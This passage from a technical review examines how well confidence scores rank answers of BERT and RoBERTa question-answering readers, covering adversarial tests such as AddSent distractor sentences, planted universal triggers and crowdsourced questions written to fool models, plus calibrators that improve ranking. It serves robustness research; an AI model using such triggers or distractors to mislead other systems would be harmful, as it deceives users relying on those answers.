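Jia and Liang tested sixteen published pre-BERT models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent. Their AddOneSent scores average 46.6, so choosing the worst sentence accounts for about 10 points of the 39-point fall. On the four models they used to develop the method, average F1 fell from 75.7 to 31.3 with AddSent, 46.1 with AddCommon and 6.7 with AddAny. AddAny leaves too few correct answers to test ranking well.

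People had an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. Jia and Liang attribute much of the AddSent drop to ordinary mistakes, since AddSent counts the worst of up to five attempts at a question. When people got a question right on the original passage and wrong on the modified one, 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four main models.

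Nearly all of these errors are real mistakes. Among 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question. Lenient marking would therefore barely improve the ranking on AddSent. On TriviaQA, by contrast, many of the confident errors that Kamath and colleagues checked were acceptable answers or near misses.

The ensemble more often stayed correct despite the added sentence when the question closely matched the original passage. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with that passage, compared with 21.0% of those it then got wrong. It also did better on short questions. Those of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang explain that when AddSent changes one word of a long question, most of the words remain and the added sentence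 still looks relevant, whereas one changed word in a short question can make the added sentence irrelevant.

### An almost flat ranking

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, measured MaxProb on AddSent with a reader based on RoBERTa, a more extensively trained successor to BERT. They trained it on SQuAD, where it reached an F1 of 92.2. They removed the unmodified passages from AddSent, leaving 2,560 modified ones. Jia and Liang used only 1,000 questions, so this set must include several added sentences for many questions, not just the worst one for each.

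The table gives the average F1 when the reader answers only the questions on which MaxProb is highest.

| Test data | Top 25% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, modified passages | 72.4 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 62.1 |
| HotpotQA | 79.7 | 75.9 | 72.2 | 66.3 |

The reader had its best overall F1 on AddSent, but MaxProb was least useful there. Answering only the most confident quarter of the questions raised F1 by 4.4 points, compared with 20.0 on TriviaQA and 13.4 on HotpotQA.

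These averages also give the approximate F1 within each quarter. On AddSent, for example, the top quarter averages 72.4 and the top half 72.1, so the second quarter averages about 71.8.

| Test data | Most confident quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, modified passages | 72.4 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 70.5 | 60.4 | 35.4 |
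| HotpotQA | 79.7 | 72.1 | 64.8 | 48.6 |

On AddSent, MaxProb still ranks some of the weaker answers lower, since the least confident quarter scores about 12 points below the most confident quarter. But the top two quarters score almost the same, so cutting coverage from 50% to 25% barely improves the score.

MaxProb's coverage-F1 AUC was 70.9 on AddSent, 76.7 on TriviaQA and 75.7 on HotpotQA. Ranking answers at random would give an AUC equal to the overall F1. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, a perfect ranking would score between 92 and 94 on each dataset. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random, MaxProb would then score about 0.89 on AddSent, 0.51 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on HotpotQA. The TriviaQA and HotpotQA scores are close to the 0.59 estimated earlier for a BERT reader on unfamiliar datasets, while the AddSent score is much closer to random.

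The weakness also appears when half the questions come from ordinary SQuAD. Ye and Durrett report an AUC of 85.0 when the other half comes from AddSent, 88.7 with TriviaQA and about 87.5 with HotpotQA. Judging by the reader's separate F1 scores, its answers were most accurate on the AddSent mixture, so the lower AUC there must come from worse ranking.

### Flat and inverted rankings

Chen and Durrett obtained a worse result with a BERT-base reader on adversarial SQuAD. At low coverage, when the reader answered only the questions it was most confident about, its answers were very inaccurate. They concluded that selecting questions by BERT's confidence is not an effective way to raise accuracy on these passages.

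This could describe a flat ranking, in which accuracy is the same at every level of confidence, or an inverted ranking, in which less confident answers are more accurate. The ranking could also fail only among the most confident answers. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't improve the accuracy of the displayed answers if the ranking is flat, and reduces it if the ranking is inverted. The table shows all three patterns for 100 answers, 50 of them correct. Answers in the same row count as ties in the AUROC.

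| Confidence | Answers | Correct, flat | Correct, inverted | Correct, failure at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 60 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| Low | 20 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

In the last column, AUROC is the same as for a flat ranking, but a system that shows only the high-confidence answers is wrong 80% of the time. A developer could improve accuracy by withholding the low-confidence answers, but raising the threshold further would undo the gain. Testing for this pattern requires measuring accuracy at several coverages, because neither AUROC nor the accuracy of the top answers is enough. Chen and Durrett describe the top of BERT's ranking, so their finding fits an inverted ranking or a failure at the top. It also fits a flat ranking if "very inaccurate" means no better than BERT's low average.

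MaxProb can become inverted on other tasks, so that wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones. Ye and Durrett took a RoBERTa model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used it to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Its accuracy was 50.5%, and the AUC of its MaxProb was 41.2, where 50 is chance. A developer could use an inverted score by reversing the order, but would need labelled examples to establish that it is inverted, and reversing it would ruin the ranking on ordinary questions.

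Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from 2,000 AddSent examples. They tested a BERT reader with a calibrator that used the same kinds of input as Kamath and colleagues' calibrator, including the reader's confidence. Its AUROC was 0.54 after training on AddSent and 0.52 after training on other datasets, barely better than chance. Its coverage at 80% accuracy was about 25%, which suggests that its highest-ranked answers were more accurate than average. However, a calibrator can correct an inverted score, so these results do not establish how the reader's own confidence ranked the answers.

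Varshney and colleagues report a risk-coverage AUC of 33.7 for MaxProb on adversarial question answering, against 6.7 on SQuAD. They do not name the adversarial datasets or give the model's accuracy on them. A random ranking has an AUC equal to the error rate on average, so without that rate we cannot tell how well MaxProb still separated correct answers from wrong ones.

### Why the two readers might differ

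The two main tests differ in several ways.

| | RoBERTa test | BERT test |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary SQuAD | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Confidence score | Probability of the predicted answer | Start probability plus end probability |
| Questions | All types | Only those with a question word such as "who" and a usable grammatical analysis |
| Added sentences | AddSent, several per question | Probably AddOneSent |
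| F1 on modified passages | 68.0 | 52.6 on AddOneSent, 39.2 on AddSent |

Chen and Durrett describe the data for their confidence test only as "Adversarial SQuAD", but their model's F1 in that test matches its F1 on AddOneSent.

BERT's lower accuracy could be enough to flatten or invert its ranking. Let $L$ be the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the fake one, and suppose that all other spans are negligible. The reader is right when $L$ is positive but, as in the earlier example with two dates, its confidence depends only on the size of $L$. If $L$ varies across questions according to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the share of correct answers among those with a lead of $\ell$ is

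$$P(\text{correct} \mid |L| = \ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu\ell/\sigma^2}} .$$

When $\mu$ is positive, this share rises with the lead, so the ranking has the usual direction. When $\mu$ is 0, the share is one half at every lead, so the lead does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. When $\mu$ is negative, the fake answer usually wins, and tends to win by more than the true answer does, so the ranking is inverted. The table applies this to the three F1 scores on modified passages, treating each score as the share of answers that are correct.

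| Reader and passages | Correct overall | Predicted share correct in the most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, AddSent | 68% | 84% |
| BERT, AddOneSent | 53% | 55% |
| BERT, AddSent | 39% | 28% |

According to this simple model, BERT's confidence would barely separate right answers from wrong ones on AddOneSent, and on AddSent its more confident answers would be wrong more often. Nearly half of its most confident answers on AddOneSent would be wrong. The simple model predicts an F1 of 84 for RoBERTa's most confident quarter, but the actual F1 was 72.4. RoBERTa must therefore have made more confident errors than symmetrical leads would produce, perhaps because answers from some of the added sentences outscored the correct ones by a very wide margin.

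The scoring rule is a less likely explanation. The two scores disagree mainly when the start and end probabilities are far apart, which can happen if the model puts the end of the span, but not the start, in an added sentence. Jia and Liang saw signs of this in the single BiDAF model, which gave answers of more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures. Such cases seem too rare to reverse a useful ranking, though BERT may produce more of them.

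The choice of questions could matter more. AddSent has ready-made fake answers for people, dates and places, so it may work particularly well on "who", "when" and "where" questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run both readers on the same passages, compute both scores, and report accuracy at every coverage level.

### Does confidence follow word overlap?

Chen and Durrett suggest that BERT relies too heavily on word overlap and is therefore most confident when the added sentence closely resembles the question. Overlap is a useful cue on ordinary data. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) reports that, on most extractive datasets, baseline models did better when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question. Jia and Liang's finding about long questions also fits this explanation, since longer questions share more words with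 the added sentence. But both results concern which answer a model chooses, while the hypothesis concerns its confidence.

A simple count of shared words doesn't explain the error in the Jeff Dean example. Without function words, the question contains "name", "quarterback", "38", "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII". The sentence about John Elway contains the last four, while the added sentence contains only "quarterback" and "Bowl", so a model that counted shared words would have kept the correct answer. The added sentence scores higher if we divide by length, because two of its 11 words match, compared with four of 34 in the Elway sentence. It may also score higher on similarity of meaning, since AddSent picks replacements with similar word vectors. A test of the hypothesis would have to specify which measure of similarity it uses.

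Some text can mislead a model without matching the content of the question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) planted a fixed answer in SQuAD passages and surrounded it with words chosen to attract the model. They then cut every question down to its question word. BiDAF gave the planted answer to every "who", "when" and "where" question and to 96.0% of the "why" questions, so an answer of the right type next to suitable words was enough to mislead it.

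Researchers could test the overlap hypothesis directly by recording MaxProb for each modified passage, along with the question's similarity to the added sentence and to the true sentence. If the hypothesis is right, MaxProb on wrong answers should rise as the added sentence becomes more similar to the question relative to the true sentence. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading benchmark, already relates models' performance to the similarity between questions and trap sentences, and the same analysis could use confidence instead of performance.

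A correlation with question length would not be conclusive, because long questions differ from short ones in other ways. A stronger test would take an added sentence that misleads the model and replace the words it shares with the question, one at a time, with synonyms. MaxProb should fall with each replacement as long as the model still gives the fake answer. Replacing words that do not occur in the question should have much less effect. Even this result would not establish that the ranking is inverted, because the wrong answers would also have to score higher than correct answers to other questions.

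### Planted triggers and questions written to fool a model

The triggers that Wallace and colleagues developed are the most direct attack on confidence among these tests. For "where" questions the planted answer is "new york". The search chooses the surrounding words to minimise the sum of the start and end losses for that answer, averaged over many passages. For one passage this sum is

$$-\log P_{\text{start}} - \log P_{\text{end}} = -\log\,(P_{\text{start}} \times P_{\text{end}}),$$

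so the search raises the product that many systems use as their confidence score.

Wallace and colleagues optimised the triggers for BiDAF, which gave exactly the planted answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, 46.7% of "where" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. These success rates do not measure how confident the model was in the planted answers compared with the correct ones. The search can reduce its average loss by slightly raising the planted answer's score on questions where the attack still fails, so it does not guarantee high scores where the planted answer wins. When Chen and Durrett tried the triggers on BERT, F1 fell by 8 to 17 points, depending on the type of question, which was much less than with AddSent. They measured accuracy on the triggers but did not rank the answers by confidence.

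AdversarialQA pairs unmodified passages with adversarial questions. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions about a passage until a model answered one wrongly, defined as an F1 of 40% or less. They did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, and collected 12,000 questions for each.

These questions cannot test how well the original model ranks its answers, because AUROC needs at least one correct and one wrong answer, and the model got none exactly right. Copies of the models trained with a different random seed did get some right, with exact match of 10.7% for BiDAF, 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa. A stronger model would allow a better test. For example, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD had an exact match of 48.9% on the questions written to fool BiDAF, which leaves many correct and wrong answers to rank. Bartolo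 and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence.

AdversarialQA could also help test the overlap hypothesis, because its questions resemble their passages less than SQuAD's do. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written to fool RoBERTa. If confidence rises with overlap, MaxProb should tend to be low on these questions. If they were mixed with ordinary SQuAD questions, many of the errors would fall near the bottom of the ranking, where a threshold can remove them. On AddSent, the same tendency would push errors towards the top of the ranking.

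### How far the results apply to ordinary text

AddSent follows a narrow pattern that models can learn to recognise. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with uncorrected AddSent sentences in its training passages, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. On this version, the retrained model scored only 39.2 F1, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

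Ye and Durrett found something similar with RoBERTa. Further training on 500 modified passages raised its F1 on AddSent from 68.0 to 84.3, while 500 TriviaQA examples raised its F1 on TriviaQA only from 62.1 to 64.0. They describe the AddSent data as synthetic and very specific. A change of domain seems to bring many different difficulties that a few hundred examples do not cover.

Ordinary passages also contain plausible wrong answers. An article about American football, for example, may mention many games, dates and quarterbacks. But not every passage has such distractors, and nobody wrote them to resemble the question. AddSent therefore tests how MaxProb behaves when a strong distractor is present, but doesn't measure how often that happens. The results on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where MaxProb still ranked answers usefully, are a better guide for a system that moves to a new domain without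 an adversary.

Distractors are more common in systems that retrieve several passages for each question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied them with small open language models, which generated an answer and stated their confidence as a percentage. In a controlled test, two of the models received a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two distractors that were contradictory, related but unhelpful, or irrelevant. The table gives the average fall in AUROC on Natural Questions and Bamboogle, whose questions require combining facts.

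| Distracting passages | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 9.1% | 16.1% |
| Related but unhelpful | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Irrelevant | 8.6% | 15.7% |

Average confidence stayed about the same on contradictory passages and rose on the other two kinds. The contradictory passages are a harsher test than AddSent because they support a different answer to the same question, and a careful reader could not always tell which passage to believe.

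The irrelevant passages lowered AUROC more than the related ones did, even though they had no overlap in meaning with the question. Resemblance to the question therefore cannot explain the larger drop, at least for confidence that a model states in words. Liu and colleagues suggest that the additional text itself made the models overconfident.

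## What improves the ranking, and under which conditions

MaxProb uses only the probability that a reader assigns to its top answer. Researchers have tried adding the remaining probabilities, the passage length, the results of repeated runs, the reader's internal vectors, or evidence about which words produced the answer. Most of these additions improve the ranking in some settings. How much they help depends on whether the test questions come from one domain or several, and on which labelled examples the developer has.

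### Other probabilities and passage length

Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, as a calibrator. Its seven inputs are the top five softmax probabilities, the passage length, and the answer length. Its estimate replaces MaxProb as the confidence score without changing the question-answering model's answers.

The calibrator was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions held out from the reader's training and 1,600 questions from one other dataset, each labeled by whether the reader answered it correctly. Another 400 questions from each source were used to choose the forest's settings. The test mixture always used a different second dataset, so it included a domain absent from the calibrator's training data. The results are averages over all 20 such pairings of the five other datasets.

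| Confidence score | Risk-coverage AUC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than two thirds of the coverage gain at 80% accuracy required no out-of-domain examples. The calibrator mainly recovered SQuAD answers that MaxProb had wrongly withheld. SQuAD questions made up 68% of the questions it answered, compared with 62% for MaxProb. After accounting for each method's coverage, the calibrator answered about 650 more SQuAD questions out of 8,000 total questions, roughly three quarters of them correctly, and about 30 fewer out-of-domain questions.

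Removing all five probabilities lowered coverage at 80% accuracy to 24.6%, so the length inputs are of little use alone. Removing only the top probability lowered coverage by less than a percentage point, probably because the other four contain much of the same information. Of the inputs removed one at a time, passage length mattered most, as the earlier discussion of rival spans would suggest.

Adding question length and word overlap between question and passage did not improve the calibrator. Kamath and colleagues suspect that these features mislead the calibrator, which can learn unreliable cues just as the reader can. A long SQuAD question offers more words to match with the passage, but a long HotpotQA question may combine several conditions that the reader cannot handle.

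The calibrator beat MaxProb in every pairing of a second training dataset with an unknown dataset, but it gained most when the two were alike. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web text, helped with the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA.

### Repeated runs with dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training, but leaving it on at test time makes the probabilities vary slightly from run to run. Kamath and colleagues ran the reader 30 times on each question and tried two confidence scores, the average probability of the chosen answer and the variance of that probability, with low variance counting as high confidence.

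| Confidence score | Risk-coverage AUC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | 28.1 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Dropout mean | 18.4 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, SQuAD only | 17.8 | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, SQuAD and one other dataset | 17.3 | 60.0% | 35.0% |

The mean needs no labelled examples, yet it did slightly better than the trained calibrator without dropout. The variance did much worse than MaxProb, probably because it ignores how high the probability is. Suppose two runs give one answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, and give another answer 0.30 both times. The second answer has zero variance, so it ranks first, even though its mean is 0.30 and the first answer's is 0.90.

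Running the model 30 times per question takes about 30 times as much computation as running it once, and the developer needs access to the model's internals. The seven-feature calibrator needs only the question-answering model's outputs.

### Agreement between training checkpoints

ConsCal, a method proposed by Si and colleagues, compares versions of the reader saved at five points during training. The last version supplies the answer. The answer gets a confidence of 1 if enough of the five versions agree with it, and 0 otherwise. The required number comes from in-domain development data.

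In one example, the question is who sang "You'll Be A Woman Soon" in the film *Pulp Fiction*. The passage mentions both Urge Overkill, the band on the soundtrack, and Neil Diamond, whose song they covered. The reader model chose the band after the first and third rounds of training but switched to Neil Diamond by the fifth. Its softmax confidence in this wrong answer was 0.93, or 0.58 after temperature scaling, while ConsCal gave the same answer a confidence of 0.

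ConsCal lowered MacroCE from 44.5% to 31.7% on Natural Questions, the training domain, and from 46.2% to 39.0% on HotpotQA. MacroCE does not generally measure ranking, but it equals 1 minus AUROC when every score is either 0 or 1, as ConsCal's are. ConsCal's AUROC was therefore about 0.68 on Natural Questions and 0.61 on HotpotQA, where a baseline that gave 1 to the answers with the highest softmax confidence and 0 to the rest had an AUROC of about 0.56.

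This comparison favours ConsCal, but it reduces softmax confidence to two levels, which discards most of its ranking. The AUROC of the full softmax score is unknown. A two-level score also gives a developer little choice of coverage, because all answers with a confidence of 1 are tied. Si and colleagues also tried a graded version of ConsCal, whose MacroCE was slightly worse than the original's but better than the older methods'.

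Five separately trained readers that voted on the answer had a MacroCE of 32.2% on Natural Questions and 41.0% on HotpotQA. Checkpoints from a single training run therefore worked at least as well, with a fifth of the training. In the small study of human judgements described earlier, annotators who saw ConsCal's scores reached an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for those who saw temperature-scaled scores. They would have reached 0.64 by following ConsCal every time.

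### The reader's internal representation

Zhang and colleagues summarized the question and passage for their calibrator by averaging the reader's last-layer vectors over all tokens, which yields 768 numbers. One version added a second average, computed after machine-translating the passage into another language and back to vary its wording. The table gives coverage at 80% accuracy.

| Calibrator's input | SQuAD mixed with Natural Questions | AddSent, after training on AddSent | AddSent, after training on other datasets |
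|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, dropout statistics and lengths | 53.4% | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| Average vector | 57.8% | 35.6% | 25.3% |
| All of the above | 59.1% | 35.8% | 26.8% |
| All of the above and the reworded passage | 60.7% | 37.3% | 27.5% |

On AddSent, the vectors raised coverage by about 10 points, but only when the calibrator had trained on AddSent examples. After training on other datasets, even the fullest version had an AUROC of 0.55. The reader's representation evidently contains signs of this kind of error, but a calibrator does not learn to detect them from ordinary datasets.

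On mixtures, part of the benefit may come from recognising which dataset a question comes from. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the reader's vectors for SQuAD and HotpotQA, a straight line almost separated the two datasets, while correct and wrong answers were much harder to separate. They also tested a calibrator that represented the question and passage with a general-purpose BERT model and had no access to the reader. On the same mixture, it predicted whether answers were right with 63.5% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for the reader's own confidence and 65.8% for the reader's vectors. The type of question and passage alone therefore predicts a good deal about correctness.

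### Which words produced the answer

On AddSent, a wrong answer often comes from a sentence about the wrong event or person. Ye and Durrett tried to detect this by measuring which words the reader had relied on. They used LIME, a method that explains a prediction by hiding parts of the input:

1. A program makes 2,048 copies of the question and passage, masks different tokens in each, and runs the reader on all of them.
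2. It fits a simple formula to the results, $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked. Copies closer to the original count for more. The weight $\phi_i$ estimates how much token $i$ supports the reader's answer.
3. Another program labels each token by its part of speech and by whether it belongs to the question, the passage or the answer.
4. The weights of all tokens with the same label are added up, giving totals such as the support from proper nouns in the question.
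5. A random forest receives these 78 totals, 78 features that describe the tokens without their weights, and the seven inputs used by Kamath and colleagues. It learns from 500 labelled examples to predict whether the answer is correct.

In the earlier example about where the Broncos practised, removing "Broncos" hardly changed the reader's confidence, so LIME would give that word a weight near zero. A low total weight for the proper nouns in a question would indicate to the calibrator that the answer may be wrong. This total was the most important feature on AddSent.

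The next table gives the coverage-F1 AUC when the calibrator trains and is tested on the same kind of data.

| Test data | MaxProb | Calibrator with seven inputs | With token labels added | With LIME totals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, modified passages | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

With the calibrator, the most confident quarter of answers on AddSent had an average F1 of 92.3, up from 72.4 with MaxProb. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one, the calibrator improved the ranking from about 0.89 to 0.39. The gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were much smaller. Just 100 labelled examples raised the AUC on AddSent to 78.7, but the seven-input calibrator needed more than 100 to match MaxProb on either of the other two datasets.

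The AddSent figures may somewhat overstate how well the calibrators work. Many AddSent questions appear several times with different added sentences, and both Ye and Durrett and Zhang and colleagues split their data at random. Unless they kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split, the calibrators were tested on some questions that were also in their training data.

### When the calibrator moves to new data

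Ye and Durrett also tested the calibrators on datasets they had not been trained on. The LIME version transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, beating MaxProb by a little over one point, but it did not transfer to or from AddSent. After training on TriviaQA, it had an AUC of 69.3 on AddSent, slightly below MaxProb's 70.9. After training on AddSent, it had an AUC of 71.4 on HotpotQA, against 75.7 for MaxProb. Training a calibrator on one artificial attack may therefore make the ranking worse on ordinary data.

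The results were better when half the questions in both training and testing came from SQuAD.

| Other half of training data | Other half of test data | MaxProb | Seven inputs | LIME calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | AddSent | 85.0 | 85.6 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA | AddSent | 85.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| AddSent | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| AddSent | HotpotQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 91.9 |

Here the LIME calibrator transferred in both directions. It may have learned from the SQuAD examples how much the model normally relies on the question, and then ranked ordinary SQuAD answers above answers to modified passages. That would raise the AUC on the mixture without improving the ranking within AddSent. These calibrators were also trained on 2,000 examples instead of 500, so the SQuAD half may not be the only cause. Separate figures for each half of the test set would help distinguish these explanations.

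The seven inputs helped little when AddSent was the unfamiliar half of the data. Passage length separates SQuAD from many other datasets, but an AddSent passage is a SQuAD passage with one extra sentence, so the two differ little in length.

### How well each part of the question matches

Chen and Durrett replaced the standard reader with one that must match every part of the question to the passage. A language tool divides the question and the passage into actions and the phrases attached to them, such as "played", "Super Bowl 50" and "what day". A BERT-based model scores possible matches between these parts, and a search finds a set of matches with a high total score. The answer comes from the passage part matched to the question part that contains the question word.

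To pick the date in the sentence about the "Champ Bowl", the model has to match "Super Bowl 50" to "Champ Bowl". That match gets a low score even if all the others are good. The worst alignment gap measures how far the weakest match falls below the highest match score available for that question:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{(q,c)}\,\bigl(S_{\max} - S(q,c)\bigr),$$

where $S(q,c)$ is the score for matching question part $q$ to passage part $c$, and the maximum runs over the chosen matches. (The paper prints a minimum here, but its text describes the worst match.) A small gap means high confidence.

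Suppose a wrong answer rests on matches scored 10, 10 and 3, and a correct answer to another question rests on matches scored 8, 7 and 7. Ranking by total score puts the wrong answer first, 23 to 22. If the best available scores for the two questions are 10 and 8, the wrong answer's weakest match is 7 below the best and the correct answer's is 1 below, so ranking by the smaller gap puts the correct answer first. This subtraction matters because Chen and Durrett found that the scale of match scores varies between questions, much as the level of the logits does.

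On adversarial SQuAD, where the standard BERT reader's confidence had failed, F1 rose as the system was limited to questions with smaller gaps. A stricter rule, which allowed names to match only identical names, gave an F1 of 71.4 at 60% coverage, 8.6 points higher than when the system answered every question. Selecting questions by the gap gave an even higher F1 at the same coverage. Neither method used adversarial examples in training.

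The comparison changes the reader as well as the confidence score, so it does not show how well the gap would rank a standard reader's answers. The new reader is also less accurate on ordinary SQuAD (84.5 F1 against 87.8), and the test covered only questions that the language tool could analyse. Chen and Durrett did not report how well the gap ranks answers in other domains. The gap could be less useful there if correct answers depend on paraphrases that the model matches poorly. They note that the model already matches verbs unreliably.

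### Logit margins and distances to past errors

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) criticize softmax scores because multiplying all logits by a constant can change how the scores rank different inputs. One of their alternatives is the margin between the two highest raw logits, which ranks inputs the same way at any scale. MaxProb approaches this ranking as the temperature falls towards zero. They found margin scores more reliable than softmax scores for a range of pretrained classifiers, including under moderate shifts.

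The margin between the top two spans can mislead because the runner-up may be another version of the same answer. In the four-token example, the runner-up to "Levi's Stadium" was the full phrase that contains it, only 1 logit behind, so the margin would be small even if both were acceptable. Comparing the answer with the best span that does not overlap it might work better. The margin also does not help with a distractor, because if only the true and the fake answer are plausible, it ranks questions exactly as MaxProb does.

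Using raw scores, which keep the overall level that softmax removes, can make the ranking worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that retrieves passages for questions from Natural Questions. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 10.4% of questions when its confidence was the product of the raw passage and answer scores, compared with 28.9% when each score first went through softmax.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical theorem on choosing between two hypotheses. It implies that the best score for input $x$ is $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the model gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. This agrees with the earlier proof about the true chance of correctness, $\eta$. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, then

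$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} \cdot \frac{1-a}{a},$$

and the last factor is the same for every input, so both scores give the same order.

Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by comparing an input's internal vector with those of training examples. If $u$ is the distance to nearby examples that the model got right and $v$ the distance to nearby examples it got wrong, one of their scores is essentially $\log(v/u)$. An input far from all training data can still score well if it is closer to past successes than to past failures, a distinction that a detector of unfamiliar inputs does not make.

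They report that these distance scores, especially when combined with logit scores, outperformed existing methods on image and language classification under shift. No result is available for extractive question answering. A developer would need enough wrong answers to measure distances to, and past failures on SQuAD may be of little help in detecting failures in a new domain. This could be a serious limit, since on AddSent the reader's vectors helped only after training on similar attacks.

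### Why a large comparison found so little improvement

Varshney and colleagues concluded from 17 datasets that no method was consistently and considerably better than MaxProb. This seems to contradict the results above. Their appendix gives the risk-coverage AUC (lower is better) for question answering.

| Confidence score | SQuAD | Unfamiliar datasets | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.7 | 46.7 | 33.7 |
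| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.0 | 44.4 | 33.1 |
| Random forest calibrator | 6.2 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| Regression calibrator | 6.3 | 45.9 | 33.2 |
| BERT calibrator that reads the text | 14.7 | 60.3 | 47.9 |

For question answering, every method except the last beat MaxProb by a small amount in all three settings. The paper's statement that all methods did worse than MaxProb on adversarial data is therefore not true for this task. It reflects the results on two other tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and detecting duplicate questions. However, the adversarial question-answering figures are weak evidence because the paper names no adversarial dataset for this task.

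The small gains are consistent with the larger ones on mixtures, because Varshney and colleagues appear to have scored each test dataset separately, and a calibrator has less to correct when all the questions come from one dataset. They also trained their calibrators only on SQuAD, but this probably matters less. When Kamath and colleagues tested without any SQuAD questions, a calibrator trained entirely on out-of-domain data still gained almost nothing. On mixtures, even a calibrator trained only on SQuAD raised coverage by more than 5 points.

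Ye and Durrett's results support this explanation for ordinary domains. With 500 labelled examples from the test domain, the seven-input calibrator changed the AUC by −0.1 on TriviaQA and +1.1 on HotpotQA. With the LIME totals, which describe how the reader arrived at each answer, the changes were +2.0 and +2.5.

The results on AddSent fit this pattern less well. In Ye and Durrett's tests, the seven inputs raised the AUC on AddSent by 5.9, although all the questions came from one dataset. With similar inputs, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC barely above chance on AddSent. The two studies used different readers and prepared AddSent differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

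Scoring each dataset separately may also explain why the calibrator that reads the text failed. Its AUC of 60.3 on the unfamiliar datasets is close to the roughly 61 expected from a random order. The text-based calibrator that Zhang and colleagues tested did better than the question-answering model's own confidence, but they tested it on a mixture of datasets, where it could benefit from recognising which dataset a question came from.

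### Labels for the reader or for the calibrator

A developer with labelled examples from the new domain can use them to train a calibrator or to improve the reader itself. Kamath and colleagues tried both. When the labelled examples came from a different unfamiliar dataset than the test questions, the calibrator did better, with an AUC of 18.5 (lower is better) against 19.6 for MaxProb from a reader retrained on SQuAD and the extra examples. When they came from the same dataset as the test questions, the retrained reader did better, with an AUC of 16.4 against 17.9 for the calibrator.

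The retrained reader won because it made fewer errors. Its exact match rose from 18% to 60% on SearchQA and from 43% to 55% on Natural Questions. Risk-coverage AUC improves with accuracy as well as with better ranking. We can estimate the quality of the ranking alone, on the scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (random), using the accuracies that Kamath and colleagues report.

| Use of labels from the test domain | Risk-coverage AUC | Ranking error, 0 to 1 |
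|---|---|---|
| None, MaxProb | 20.5 | 0.36 |
| Train a calibrator | 17.9 | 0.27 |
| Retrain the reader, then use MaxProb | 16.4 | 0.38 |

By this estimate, retraining left the ranking about as poor as before, and only the calibrator improved it. The two methods address different problems, so a calibrator for the retrained reader might do better than either alone. It would need labelled examples that were not used to train the reader.

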